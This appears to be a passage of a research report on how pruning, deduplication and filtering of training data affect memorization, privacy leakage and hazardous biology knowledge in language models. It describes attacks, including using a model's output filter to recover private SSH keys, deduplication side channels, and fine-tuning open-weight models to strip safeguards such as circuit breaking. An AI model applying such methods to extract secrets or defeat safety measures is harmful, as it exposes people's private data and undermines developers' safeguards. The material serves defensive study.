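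The addresses extracted only after the deletion had been close to extraction from the beginning. The first model gave them lower perplexity than addresses never extracted from any model, and about the same perplexity as the addresses extracted from it. Deleting that first group may have led the later model to learn the newly extracted ones better, or it may have changed only which addresses could be extracted.

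The second possible explanation is greedy decoding, which the researchers used for these tests. Suppose that after a certain prompt the model gives one John's address a probability of 0.5 and another John's address 0.3. Greedy decoding always produces the first. If the developer deletes the first address from the training data and retrains, the second becomes the most likely continuation and appears in the output, even if its probability is still 0.3. In that case, the model has not memorized the second address any more strongly, and an attacker who sampled at random could already have extracted it from the first model in about one query out of three. Measuring the probability of each address before and after deletion would distinguish the two explanations.

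Limited capacity is a less likely cause here, because the Wikipedia set has only about two million words and GPT-2-XL can store several billion bits, though pretraining will have used much of that capacity. The objection about decoding applies less to the image experiments, because a privacy attack on a classifier scores each example separately, so one example cannot hide another.

### What happens to the total

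Another experiment by Borkar and colleagues suggests the opposite. They fine-tuned ten models on the same Wikipedia passages, with 10 to 100 percent of the addresses included, in steps of 10. Each larger set of addresses contained the smaller ones. This time they generated text by sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step.

The model trained on all the addresses revealed 283 of them. The one trained on half revealed 57, fewer than the roughly 142 expected from halving the addresses alone. The researchers also compared pairs of models by how many addresses each revealed from the smaller of their two training sets. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the model trained on more addresses revealed more of the smaller set. For the first tenth of the addresses, the increase was as much as 7.5-fold.

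The experiment was designed to show the danger of adding personal data, but it can also be used to infer the effect of removing that data. Deleting a random nine tenths of the addresses from the full set would leave the people in the remaining tenth much less exposed than before. With greedy decoding, the number of extracted addresses also rose with the amount of personal data, but no faster than the data did.

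The team's experiments on training order suggest a reason. Some addresses could not be extracted right after the model trained on them but could be later, after it trained on other text, which Borkar and colleagues call assisted memorization. They found 177 such addresses and repeated the relevant stretch of training without any text that contained the names in them. This time, only 10 of the addresses could be extracted. So seeing many addresses of the form firstname.lastname helps a model produce a particular one, and deleting similar addresses removes that help.

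The experiments suggest that deleting personal data reduces the total amount leaked and the average risk to people whose data remains, but makes the data of a few of them newly extractable. A developer who audits a model, deletes the addresses found and releases the retrained model without a second audit would miss those people. Pruning for efficiency, by contrast, deletes mostly ordinary text, which leaves the remaining sensitive text less diluted. The experiments do not test this effect, because all the models were trained on the same Wikipedia passages.

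### Why a model may need to memorize rare examples

Developers could avoid the whole problem if models learned just as well without memorizing anything. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason to doubt it. The theory concerns classification, where each training example x has a label y. A learning method memorizes the label of an example if

P(model trained with the example predicts y for x) − P(model trained without it predicts y for x)

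is large. This is close to the counterfactual memorization that Zhang and colleagues later measured in language models.

Many real datasets contain a few common kinds of example and a great many rare ones. Feldman calls the rare ones the long tail, and together they can make up a large part of the data. Suppose a program learns to sort web pages by subject from 100,000 labelled pages, and 20,000 of these are the only page of their kind, such as the one page about bell-ringing. If kinds that occur once in the training set each make up, on average, one in 100,000 future pages, the 20,000 kinds together make up a fifth of future pages. A model that does not memorize single examples would have no basis for classifying that fifth. Some of the 20,000 pages will be mislabelled or so odd that nothing like them appears again, but these cannot be distinguished in training from the useful ones, so the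 best strategy is to memorize them all.

The theory predicts that keeping hard examples when pruning would concentrate the corpus on the records most exposed to privacy attacks. A model can learn common, easy kinds of text from a fraction of their copies, so a developer who wants the most learning per token would drop easy text and keep the hard, unusual text. The model can get those hard examples right only by memorizing them.

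Pruning that keeps high-loss text would keep useless secrets along with useful rare facts. If an access key and a fact about bell-ringing each occur once, both have a high loss. Only the fact helps the model predict future text, but a score based on loss alone can't distinguish the two.

Pruning the hardest examples should do the reverse. It would delete many outliers and somewhat reduce accuracy on rare subjects, and the onion effect suggests that the next most unusual examples would become more exposed. The perplexity pruning that worked best for Marion and colleagues kept the middle of the ranking and removed both the most unusual text and the easiest, so the theory gives no clear prediction for it. Deleting the easy text would leave the model more room to memorize details, but deleting the unusual text would remove many of the details it would otherwise have memorized.

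Later work has extended the theory. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* finds that, for some classification problems, the minimum an accurate learner has to memorize grows as the number of training examples shrinks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory empirically on language tasks, and it likewise treats memorization as useful when the data have a long tail. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

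### From small experiments to pretraining

In a language model, the label is the next token, so memorizing labels amounts to memorizing text. The long-tail argument should therefore roughly apply, since web text contains many rare subjects. But a model can remember a fact about bell-ringing without remembering its wording, and the theory does not require the model to be able to recite the page the fact came from.

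The onion effect is harder to apply to language models. Image classifiers usually train for dozens of passes over their data, so many examples are close to being memorized and can become memorized when others are deleted. After a single pass over a large corpus, a string with one copy is usually far from extractable, judging by Hubble's near-chance results for such strings. Removing the few extractable strings would then make few others extractable. The effect should be stronger for strings with dozens of copies, and for pages that the developer repeats after pruning.

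Competition for capacity should matter more in pretraining than in fine-tuning, because a pretraining corpus contains far more information than the model can hold. However, secrets take up almost none of that capacity. At a generous 250 bits each, all 11,908 working secrets from Leon's scan would take up about 3 million bits, or 0.01 percent of the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model. Deleting them all would free too little space to affect the memorization of anything else. A model at full capacity can also still memorize a secret that occurs often enough to be worth storing, because the secret needs so little room.

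Deleting half the web pages in a corpus is different, since it removes billions of facts and phrases that would have taken up model capacity. The Wikipedia experiment by Ye and colleagues is the nearest evidence, because they pretrained from scratch on natural text and the model memorized more of what remained. But their models were small, the text was an encyclopedia, and they designed the selection to produce that result. Pruning by quality or perplexity isn't designed to increase memorization, and any capacity it frees might go to better grammar, more facts or more personal details. Finding out which would require planting personal details in the corpus before pruning, each repeated a different number of times, then comparing a model trained on the pruned corpus with one trained on a random selection of the same size.

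## Filters for secrets and personal data, and what the removed records still reveal

Pruning for efficiency removes a password or phone number only if it is in text that scores badly. Developers who want to remove such strings use a targeted filter, which searches for the strings and deletes most copies of them and almost no other text. If it removes 95 percent of the copies of a phone number and the corpus otherwise stays the same size, the number becomes a twentieth as frequent. But every filter misses some strings, and the choice of what to delete can reveal facts about the deleted records.

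### Finding strings by shape and by context

The simplest filters use regular expressions, which describe the shape of a string. An expression for email addresses matches a run of letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, followed by an @ sign and a domain name. One for US social security numbers matches groups of three, two and four digits. Access keys are easy to find when they have a fixed prefix, such as the AKIA at the start of some Amazon key identifiers. The last digit of a credit card number is calculated from the others, so a filter that checks it can discard nine in ten random 16-digit numbers.

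Many secrets have no such mark. A key of 32 hexadecimal digits looks the same as a harmless file checksum. Leon's scan of Common Crawl avoided this confusion by counting only keys that still worked, and it found 219 types. Far more strings looked like secrets but failed this check. Some of them must be expired keys and others mere examples. A corpus filter that acted only on working keys would leave them all in place.

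Names have no fixed shape either, so developers find them with named entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled text marks the words that refer to people or places, judging partly by context. Presidio, an open tool from Microsoft, combines this method with regular expressions. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, researchers ran it on 12.8 million image captions, and it flagged names in 1.3 million of them and email addresses in 16,000. Many of the flags across all categories were wrong. The team had to remove clothing brands, cartoon characters and historical figures by hand, which is not feasible for a corpus of billions of documents.

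When a filter finds a secret or personal data, the developer can replace it with a placeholder (masking) or drop the whole document. Masking works well for a key in a programming tutorial, since the sample code is just as instructive without it. It works badly for a post that names a neighbour, describes her epilepsy and gives her email address, because masking the address leaves her name and diagnosis. Dropping the post removes everything, including any harmless text on the page. A developer could also mask pages with a few hits and drop those with many, which are more likely to be directories or leaked lists.

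FineWeb masks email and IP addresses, and Llama 3's developers removed whole websites, but both approaches leave names in most ordinary prose. Masking every name would spoil news, history and fiction, which is probably why developers focus on strings with a fixed format.

The order of masking and deduplication also affects which personal data is removed. Masking the phone numbers on the 500 staff pages built from one template makes the pages more alike. If the developer masks before running MinHash, the program will match and delete more of these pages, along with the names on them.

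CommonPool, the dataset in the audit, pairs 12.8 billion images with captions from Common Crawl. Its curators protect privacy mainly by blurring faces. A detector marks the position of each face, and the download program blurs the marked areas unless the user turns this off. The curators found that blurring hardly changed how well models performed. But they publish the face positions with the data, which a user could also use to cut out the faces.

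The curators of CommonPool and of LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind, also let people ask to have their own data removed. This helps only those who know they are in the dataset. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

### What a 95 percent detector leaves behind

If a corpus of 10 billion documents contains 10 million personal records, each in its own document, a detector that catches 95 percent of them misses 500,000. If the developer then prunes the corpus to 9 percent of its size, and the missed records survive at the same rate as other text, 45,000 remain, each making up about eleven times as large a share of the corpus as before. The filter greatly reduces the number of people at risk but doesn't protect those whose records it missed. It may even expose some of them, since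 deleting some email addresses from a fine-tuning set made others newly extractable.

Catching more records means losing more harmless documents. Suppose the detector also flags one harmless document in 1,000. Dropping every flagged document then removes about 10 million harmless ones along with 9.5 million records, or about 0.2 percent of the corpus. If raising the catch rate to 99 percent means flagging one harmless document in 50, the developer loses about 200 million harmless documents, roughly 475 additional ones for each of the 400,000 extra records caught. These rates are invented, but any detector that judges doubtful cases has to trade missed records against lost harmless documents.

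The danger from the missed records also depends on whether the misses are independent. Take a phone number that occurs ten times. If the detector misses each copy independently with a probability of 5 percent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one copy stays, but rarely more than one or two. If the detector fails on that number's format, it misses all ten. On average, half a copy remains in both cases. On the cubic curve that Kandpal and colleagues measured, however, a string with ten copies turns up 1,000 times as often as a string with one. Counting a single-copy string as one regeneration, the expected total is

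- about 1.3 if the misses are independent
- 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 if the detector misses all the copies or none

Correlated misses are therefore about forty times as bad, and they are also more likely. An address written as "jane at example dot com" on one page was probably copied to other pages in that form. A name detector that does not recognize an unusual surname will tend to miss it everywhere, and models memorize text more strongly when it contains rare words.

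### Two audits

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* shows that a face detector that misses faces in a small share of images can still leave many unblurred in a large dataset. The team ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images and found 1,445 in which it detected a face but CommonPool's detector had not. A manual check confirmed real human faces in 854 of them. That is less than 1 percent of the sample, but it implies 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces in the full dataset. Most of these faces are very small, so many would be hard to recognize.

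Blurring faces also leaves personal details in the captions. The researchers found 142 samples with captions that gave a person's full name along with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Nearly all showed a face, and CommonPool's detector had marked a face in 119 of them.

The same team looked for résumés, which CommonPool's safeguards were not designed to catch. In a random 0.1% sample of the dataset, keyword searches found 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that did not look fake. The researchers counted a document as belonging to a real person only if a public profile or news item matched it on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. They confirmed 168, which implies 136,000 to 200,000 in the full dataset. This is a minimum, because many people have no public profile.

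The résumés contained home addresses, government identification numbers and, in some cases, the birth dates of the applicant's children. A regular expression would not connect a child's birth date with the child. Twenty of the 168 résumés were on more than one image-hosting site, so taking down the original would not have removed them from the web. CommonPool is made of images and captions, so the rates for a text corpus could be quite different.

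Leon's scan covers text closer to what language models train on, but that text is the raw crawl, so the scan shows only what a filter has to catch. Nearly 1,500 of the working keys were for Mailchimp, an email marketing service, and web developers had written them into the code of their pages. Many keys recurred because a software firm had used one key on all its clients' sites. The most repeated key appeared on 1,871 subdomains.

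Leon also reports that the company contacted the services whose customers were most affected, and together they replaced or cancelled several thousand keys. This works better than any filter because a cancelled key is harmless even if a model reproduces it exactly. Personal data such as a diagnosis can't be cancelled, so protecting them depends much more on filtering.

### How deduplication can reveal a deleted record

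Removing a record to protect the person it describes can itself reveal information about the record. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed this for deduplication in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. They use the term side channel for any part of the system around a model that leaks more than the model would by itself. Deduplication is one because whether it keeps one record depends on whether another is present.

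Suppose the software that filters an image classifier's training data deletes every copy of a repeated image. An attacker who wants to know whether the data contains a certain photograph of a horse can add the same photograph, labelled "ship". If the original is there, the software deletes both copies and the model never learns the wrong label. If it isn't, the planted copy stays and the model learns to label the photograph "ship". The attacker can then show the model the photograph and see which label it gives.

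Developers usually keep one copy of a duplicate, which weakens the attack because half the time the surviving copy is the planted one. The researchers got around this for near-duplicates by making eight altered versions of the photograph, each similar enough to the original to count as its duplicate but too different from the other seven to count as theirs. If the original is in the data, it links all eight into one cluster and the software keeps a single image; otherwise, all eight stay.

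The team tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. The table gives the share of training images that the attack identified when it wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 images outside the training data.

| Deduplication | Images planted per target | Share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary attack | 0 | 2.6% |
| None, best attack with planted images | 8 | 6.3% |
| Exact copies, all deleted | 1 | 98.0% |
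| Exact copies, one kept | 1 | 40.9% |
| Near-copies, one kept | 8 | 90.4% |

Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a version for text, though they did not measure it. It uses the rule that deletes any run of k tokens occurring twice. Suppose k is four words and a clinic's form reads "the patient has asthma and takes tablets". The attacker knows everything except the diagnosis. For the guess "asthma", the attacker publishes four strings that wrap each four-word run containing the guess in two unrelated words:

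- purple *the patient has asthma* kites
- purple *patient has asthma and* kites
- purple *has asthma and takes* kites
- purple *asthma and takes tablets* kites

If the guess is right, the software deletes the words in italics because they also occur in the form, leaving "purple kites" four times. If it is wrong, no run of four words repeats, and "purple" and "kites" never appear side by side. The attacker plants a similar set for every possible diagnosis, with different outer words, and checks which pair the trained model assigns the highest probability. Deduplication leaves these pairs in place because they are shorter than its minimum match length, which is also why it misses repeated access keys.

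With the usual threshold of 50 tokens and twenty possible diagnoses, the attacker would have to plant 1,000 strings and know 49 tokens on each side of the missing word. The developer's software would also have to delete the attacker's copy, but it might delete the one in the form instead. The model would have to learn a pair of phrases from 50 copies. In Hubble's 500-billion-token corpus, a simple attack could detect most biographies that appeared 64 times, but current corpora are many times larger.

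The threat is more serious for smaller collections that mix private records with text from outsiders, such as a hospital network's fine-tuning data. It matters little for public web pages, because anyone can look up whether Common Crawl contains a page. Debenedetti and colleagues advise developers to keep deduplicating, since repeated text endangers privacy much more than this attack does.

### Filters on a model's output

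Some developers also filter a trained model's output. They record every run of, say, 20 tokens from the training data in a Bloom filter and stop the model from completing any of them. This prevents verbatim recitation, but it also lets an attacker find out which strings are in the training data.

The attacker repeats a candidate string many times and asks the model to continue the pattern. Any capable model will do so unless the filter blocks it, so a failure to complete the string means that the string is in the training data. The attacker can recover a private key piece by piece by starting from its standard opening line and testing every possible next token.

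Debenedetti and colleagues simulated this attack with GPT-Neo models and 1,000 private keys for OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. They put the keys in the filter but never trained the models on them, so the models could not have memorized any. The attack still recovered about 90 percent of the keys, using around 340,000 queries on average, or about four days at one query per second. They also tried a related attack on GitHub's coding assistant Copilot and inferred from its blocked outputs that its training data probably ended in October 2021.

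For a secret, this output filter can be worse than no filter. Developers can avoid the problem by removing keys from the corpus before building the output filter, but only for the keys they find.

### Why private training does not cover the earlier steps

Differential privacy is the usual remedy when a developer wants a guarantee. A procedure is differentially private with parameter ε if adding or removing any single record changes the probability of every outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a very small allowance δ. This limits every membership inference attack. The share of true members an attack identifies can be at most about e^ε times its false-alarm rate. With ε at 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, it could identify at most about 0.03 percent of members. An attack that identifies 98 percent at that rate shows that ε is at least

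ln(0.98 / 0.0001) ≈ 9.2

Differentially private training guarantees privacy only for the dataset that the training program receives. If deduplication comes first, one record in the collected data can determine whether hundreds of others reach the program. Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-copies of one image, deduplicated the data and trained with differential privacy. They then used their attack to estimate how large ε must be for the whole system, including deduplication.

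| Promised ε | Promised limit on the factor | ε measured for the whole system, at least | Corresponding factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 1,800 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 17 | 24 million |
| 3 | 20 | 22 | 3.6 billion |

The noise was added correctly in every case, but the guarantee covered datasets that differ in one record, and after deduplication the datasets differed in 256. To get a valid guarantee, a developer also has to deduplicate with a private method and add up the privacy loss of both steps. The same applies to perplexity pruning if the developer trains the reference model on the private data, because each record then affects the scores of all the others.

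### Identifying records that pruning discarded

A developer can also leak information by sharing a pruned dataset. In *Data Lineage Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider a company that collects records, prunes them and gives the remaining records to a client. One of the discarded records might be an HIV patient's. No model trains on that record, so an ordinary membership inference attack would not detect it, even though the company collected and processed it.

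In their scenario, the attacker has the kept set and a pool of candidate records, some of which the company discarded and some of which it never had. The attacker adds a batch of candidates to the kept set, runs the pruning method again and notes which candidates it discards. The attacker repeats this with overlapping batches and counts how often each candidate is discarded. Records that the company discarded tend to have higher counts, because the method originally chose the kept set over them.

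Li and colleagues tried this with twelve pruning methods on three sets of small images. Attacks that had to classify every candidate were right 50 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some attacks were right more than 90 percent of the time, but only on the few candidates whose counts gave the clearest evidence. The attacker did not need to know how much had been pruned, because the researchers could estimate the fraction kept almost exactly by adding marked records to the collection beforehand and counting how many remained.

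The study included no text, and the scores that developers use for text would leak information differently. A document's perplexity under a fixed reference model does not depend on which other documents are present, so an attacker with the kept set and the reference model could work out the cut-offs and score any candidate. A candidate that scores within the kept range but is missing from the kept set was probably never collected, unless another rule removed it. A candidate that scores outside the range could have been discarded or never collected, and the attacker could not tell which from the kept set. Rules that compare documents with each other, such as clustering by meaning, are more exposed to the attack that Li and colleagues describe.

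This threat is realistic for companies that sell or share selections from private records, because their clients receive the kept set. It matters little for open web corpora, where the discarded pages are public. The researchers' defence blends the discarded images with unrelated ones. It cut their attack's success rate against the most exposed method from 71 to 57 percent, but it has no formal guarantee and no obvious equivalent for text.

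### Private records that only guide the selection

A hospital might use a few thousand patient records only to choose relevant pages from the public web, then train a model on those pages. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can reveal which records guided the choice, even though the model is never trained on them.

One method they attacked scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image. Suppose a public image scores 0.83, and the attacker suspects that three private images, with similarities to it of 0.71, 0.83 and 0.90, were in the guiding set. The second was almost certainly in the set, and the third cannot have been, because the score would then be 0.90. The attacker can repeat this over the 12.8 million public images in the experiment and combine the evidence. The second method, TRAK, averages the influence of all the private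 records, which hides each one better when there are many of them.

All three of their attacks assume that the attacker knows the public pool, the selection method and the private records to test. They differ in what else the attacker needs:

| What the attacker observes | Extra step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score of every public item | None | Nearly all private records identified in the worst cases |
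| Only which public items were selected | None | All private records that affected the choice recovered with the closest-match method |
| Only the finished model's answers | Plant altered items in the public pool | Up to 21.4% identified at a 1% false-alarm rate with the closest-match method; with TRAK, success is high for small private sets and falls sharply as they grow |

Scores are not always secret. Some open corpora include a quality score for each document, and companies that offer data selection as a service exchange scores and subsets with their customers. The attack on the finished model is the hardest. The attacker plants public images with odd captions, each designed to be selected only if a certain private record is present, and then looks for traces of the captions in the model. The researchers trained models to check that such traces appear, but for the attack itself they only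 checked whether the planted images were selected.

In a set of medical images, 98 percent were not the closest match to any public image, so they did not affect the closest-match scores, and the scores revealed little about them. The risk falls on the other 2 percent. When the most exposed records were removed, others became exposed in their place, as in the onion effect.

To prevent the leak, Wahdany and colleagues add random noise to each similarity, or to the average influence, before selecting data. They tested this with 1,000 private images. Without noise, the attack on the scores identified 98.4 percent of the images at a 1 percent false-alarm rate with the closest-match method, and all of them with TRAK. With noise at ε = 10, it identified 1.1 and 1.7 percent, which is close to guessing. An ε of 10 is a weak formal guarantee, because it allows one image to change the probability of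 a result by a factor of up to about 22,000. The test therefore shows protection against these attacks but not against every possible one. The researchers did not study in detail how much the noise harms the selection.

The experiments used images with captions. The text equivalent would be a quality classifier that a developer trains on private documents. Most pretraining classifiers learn from public or machine-written examples, so there is nothing private to leak. The danger is greatest when the private collection is small and specialized, which is also when developers have the most reason to use it to select public data.

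### When a model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies only to personal data. If a model trained on personal data is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the developer collected the data unlawfully. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim that filtering or pruning has made a model anonymous.

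The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, set out the test for whether a model is anonymous in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). In its view, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model and the likelihood that someone obtains them through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. Authorities decide case by case and have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else.

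European regulators are revising the rules behind this test. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), along with guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, according to IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. The draft would replace a 2014 opinion that the test for models partly relies on. Under the draft, the same data could be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with them, as the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains. Public consultation ran until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). If authorities apply this approach to models, a company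 that can only query a model might be in a different position from one that holds the weights.

The EDPB's 2024 opinion requires developers to show that the extraction risk is insignificant "for any data subject," which is a problem for anyone who relies on pruning. Pruning can lower the total number of extractable strings while raising the chance of extracting each one that remains. Because the test applies to each person, a lower total would not offset the higher risk to people whose records remain. The same problem arises with the 500,000 records that a 95 percent detector misses, because the requirement also covers the people in those records.

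Under the opinion, careful data preparation counts in a developer's favor. Authorities should examine how developers chose their sources, limited personal data and filtered out what they did not need. None of these measures is conclusive by itself. Authorities should also consider whether the developer used privacy-preserving training, such as differential privacy, and how the model performed in tests against known attacks, which prove resistance only to the attacks tested. The definition of extraction includes probabilistic extraction, so testing only with greedy decoding would be incomplete. A publicly available model may need more testing than one that only employees can use.

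The EDPB suggests that authorities ask for, among other documents, an analysis of the ratio between the amount of training data and the number of parameters. Pruning lowers this ratio unless the developer refills the corpus or trains a smaller model. A developer who cites pruning as a privacy measure would thus have to explain why a model with less text per parameter does not memorize more of each remaining record. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it can find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

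Data protection law would still apply to records that a perfect filter removed. The EDPB counts collecting and preparing the data as part of developing a model, so a developer needs a legal basis for handling a patient's record even if pruning discards it before training begins.

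## Whether pruning or filtering removes hazardous knowledge

Hazardous text has no fixed format, so the filters that find email addresses and access keys miss it. Because hazardous knowledge is harmful in any wording, a developer has to keep the model from learning a subject, which is harder than keeping it from reproducing a specific string.

### Why removing copies does little

A password may occur on one page, while research papers, theses, textbooks and lecture notes may all explain the same laboratory technique in different words. Suppose 2,000 documents in a corpus explain the technique and 200 of them are reposts. Deduplication deletes the reposts and leaves 1,800. If the developer then randomly prunes the corpus to 9 percent, the share that Beam's pipeline kept, about 160 remain. A model that needs 50 explanations to learn the technique would learn it with or without the pruning.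 The same pruning would have a 91 percent chance of deleting a password that occurs once. The document counts and the threshold of 50 are invented, and the number of explanations a real model needs depends on its size and on the subject.

Differently worded explanations can also reinforce each other. Hubble's larger model learned facts from biographies in which every copy was a paraphrase. Models can learn from brief passages as well. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short phrases in a few of its English training documents. A model could learn hazardous facts in the same way, from a few sentences in documents about something else.

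O'Brien and colleagues provide the best evidence that ordinary cleaning leaves such knowledge in place. They trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text that other developers had already deduplicated and filtered for quality. They tested it on WMDP-Bio, a public four-option exam on harmless knowledge related to biological threats. The model scored 43 percent on the questions that a model cannot answer from clues in the options, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Some of this knowledge may have come from a final training stage of 50 billion tokens, nearly a quarter of them from academic papers. The team also did not train a model on the web text before deduplication, so deduplication may have reduced the knowledge somewhat, though it clearly did not remove it.

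### Whether quality scores favour scientific papers

No study appears to have counted hazardous documents before and after pruning by a quality score, but several indirect measurements suggest that such pruning raises their share of the remaining data.

*Organize the Web* (2025) sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and format, then checked what two widely used quality filters selected. Both filters raised the share of pages on health and on science and technology, and of academic writing, tutorials and reference articles. One of them, the FineWeb-Edu filter, rates the educational value of a page. The researchers copied its mixture of topics and formats but picked the documents within each category at random. A model trained on this imitation still achieved 73 percent of the filter's gain on the knowledge test MMLU, so most of that gain came from a larger share of certain kinds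 of text.

Beam's web text shifted in a similar way, with science and engineering rising from 6 percent after exact deduplication to 24 percent at the end of the pipeline. Rathi and Radford saw the effect while planning their experiments. They wanted models that knew some medicine, but even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary FineWeb text, so they switched to the FineWeb-Edu selection.

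Some evidence suggests the opposite. The older Google classifier that Longpre and colleagues studied gave biomedical papers low scores, and a filter that looks for educational value may score a school biology page above a specialist paper. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that the FineWeb-Edu classifier mainly favours education, history and politics over business, entertainment and travel. So current quality filters probably increase a model's general knowledge of biology and medicine, but no one has measured whether they also increase the narrow part that could help someone cause mass harm.

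### Filtering biology before pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested a targeted filter in the same project, *Deep Ignorance*. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had collected as related to biological threats, and kept 6,178 terms that were rare elsewhere. The strict version of the filter drops any document with at least two of these terms, while the lenient version keeps some of those documents if a small classifier clears them.

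On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98 percent of the threat-related documents, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier reduces these false positives by an amount that depends on the score at which it rejects a document. The team set this cut-off at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42 percent for the word list alone.

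Building and running the two-stage filter took 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. It needs little computation because the word search runs on CPUs and clears more than nine in ten documents, so the classifier reads only the rest. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

The team trained the filtered models on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one, which meant repeating a small part of the remaining text. The table shows the results for each combination of filters. The researchers asked the exam questions in two formats. In the first, the model is given the four options. In the second, it is given only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25 percent on both.

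| Filter on the web text | Filter on the final 50 billion tokens | Exam, options shown | Exam, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Lenient | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Lenient | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

With the options hidden, all the filtered models score close to chance. With the options shown, they keep about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Part of that remaining lead may come from test-taking skill. In the original exam, choosing the longest option every time scores 46 percent, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. The researchers removed those 405 from the version in the table, but subtler clues may remain.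 They also ruled out unfamiliarity with exam questions as the reason the filtered models scored lower. After extra training on nearly 100,000 questions from other subjects, a filtered model and the unfiltered one each improved by about two points.

Filtering did little damage to general test scores. Scores on MMLU fell by less than two points in the worst case, and the average of the four tests rose for three of the four filtered models. Differences this small could come from the randomness of training.

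### How the filtered models stand up to attack

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can continue training it, so its safeguards have to survive fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the threat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps, covering 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times longer than models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful topics, failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on the exam.

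Filtering did not stop models from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put each question to the models with and without its abstract. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract, even though they had never learned the facts in it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning the model and then supplying the abstract.

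A chatbot that searches the web can retrieve documents that were removed from its pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find those documents without the model, so the model adds little. That argument holds for looking up a fact, but it is less convincing for a capable model that can combine and explain several technical papers its user does not understand.

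The team also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge by training the filtered models on papers that a language model had rewritten to contain errors. This had no clear benefit and often raised their exam scores, possibly because the models learned the field's vocabulary from the rewritten papers.

Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing harmful behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model can be rude without any particular knowledge, while precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents that a developer can remove.

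### Removing tokens instead of documents

A filter that removes medical text by the document must keep or discard an entire history of a port city, even if only one paragraph covers a cholera outbreak. A filter that works on single tokens can remove just the medical text. Rathi and Radford compared the two approaches, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They wanted models that knew as little medicine as possible but still knew biology.

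Their token filter has two versions. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, much as developers mask email addresses. To find the medical tokens, the researchers trained a classifier that reads the text in both directions, because the words on either side can show whether a word such as "virus" is about medicine or computing.

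One study trained models of 521 million parameters with filters that removed between 3 and 50 percent of the corpus. When token filtering and document filtering made models equally bad at medical text, token filtering did less harm to their knowledge of biology.

To express how much a filter sets a model back, Rathi and Radford measure the model's loss on medical text and ask how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

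slowdown = computation used for the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size trained, removing documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and removing tokens caused one of more than 7,000-fold. An unfiltered model would match the token-filtered one on medicine after about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They lost a little on biology questions and showed no noticeable loss on science and humanities questions outside biology and medicine.

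The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter, which is encouraging because developers care most about their largest models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They tested virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, which are closer to the real concern.

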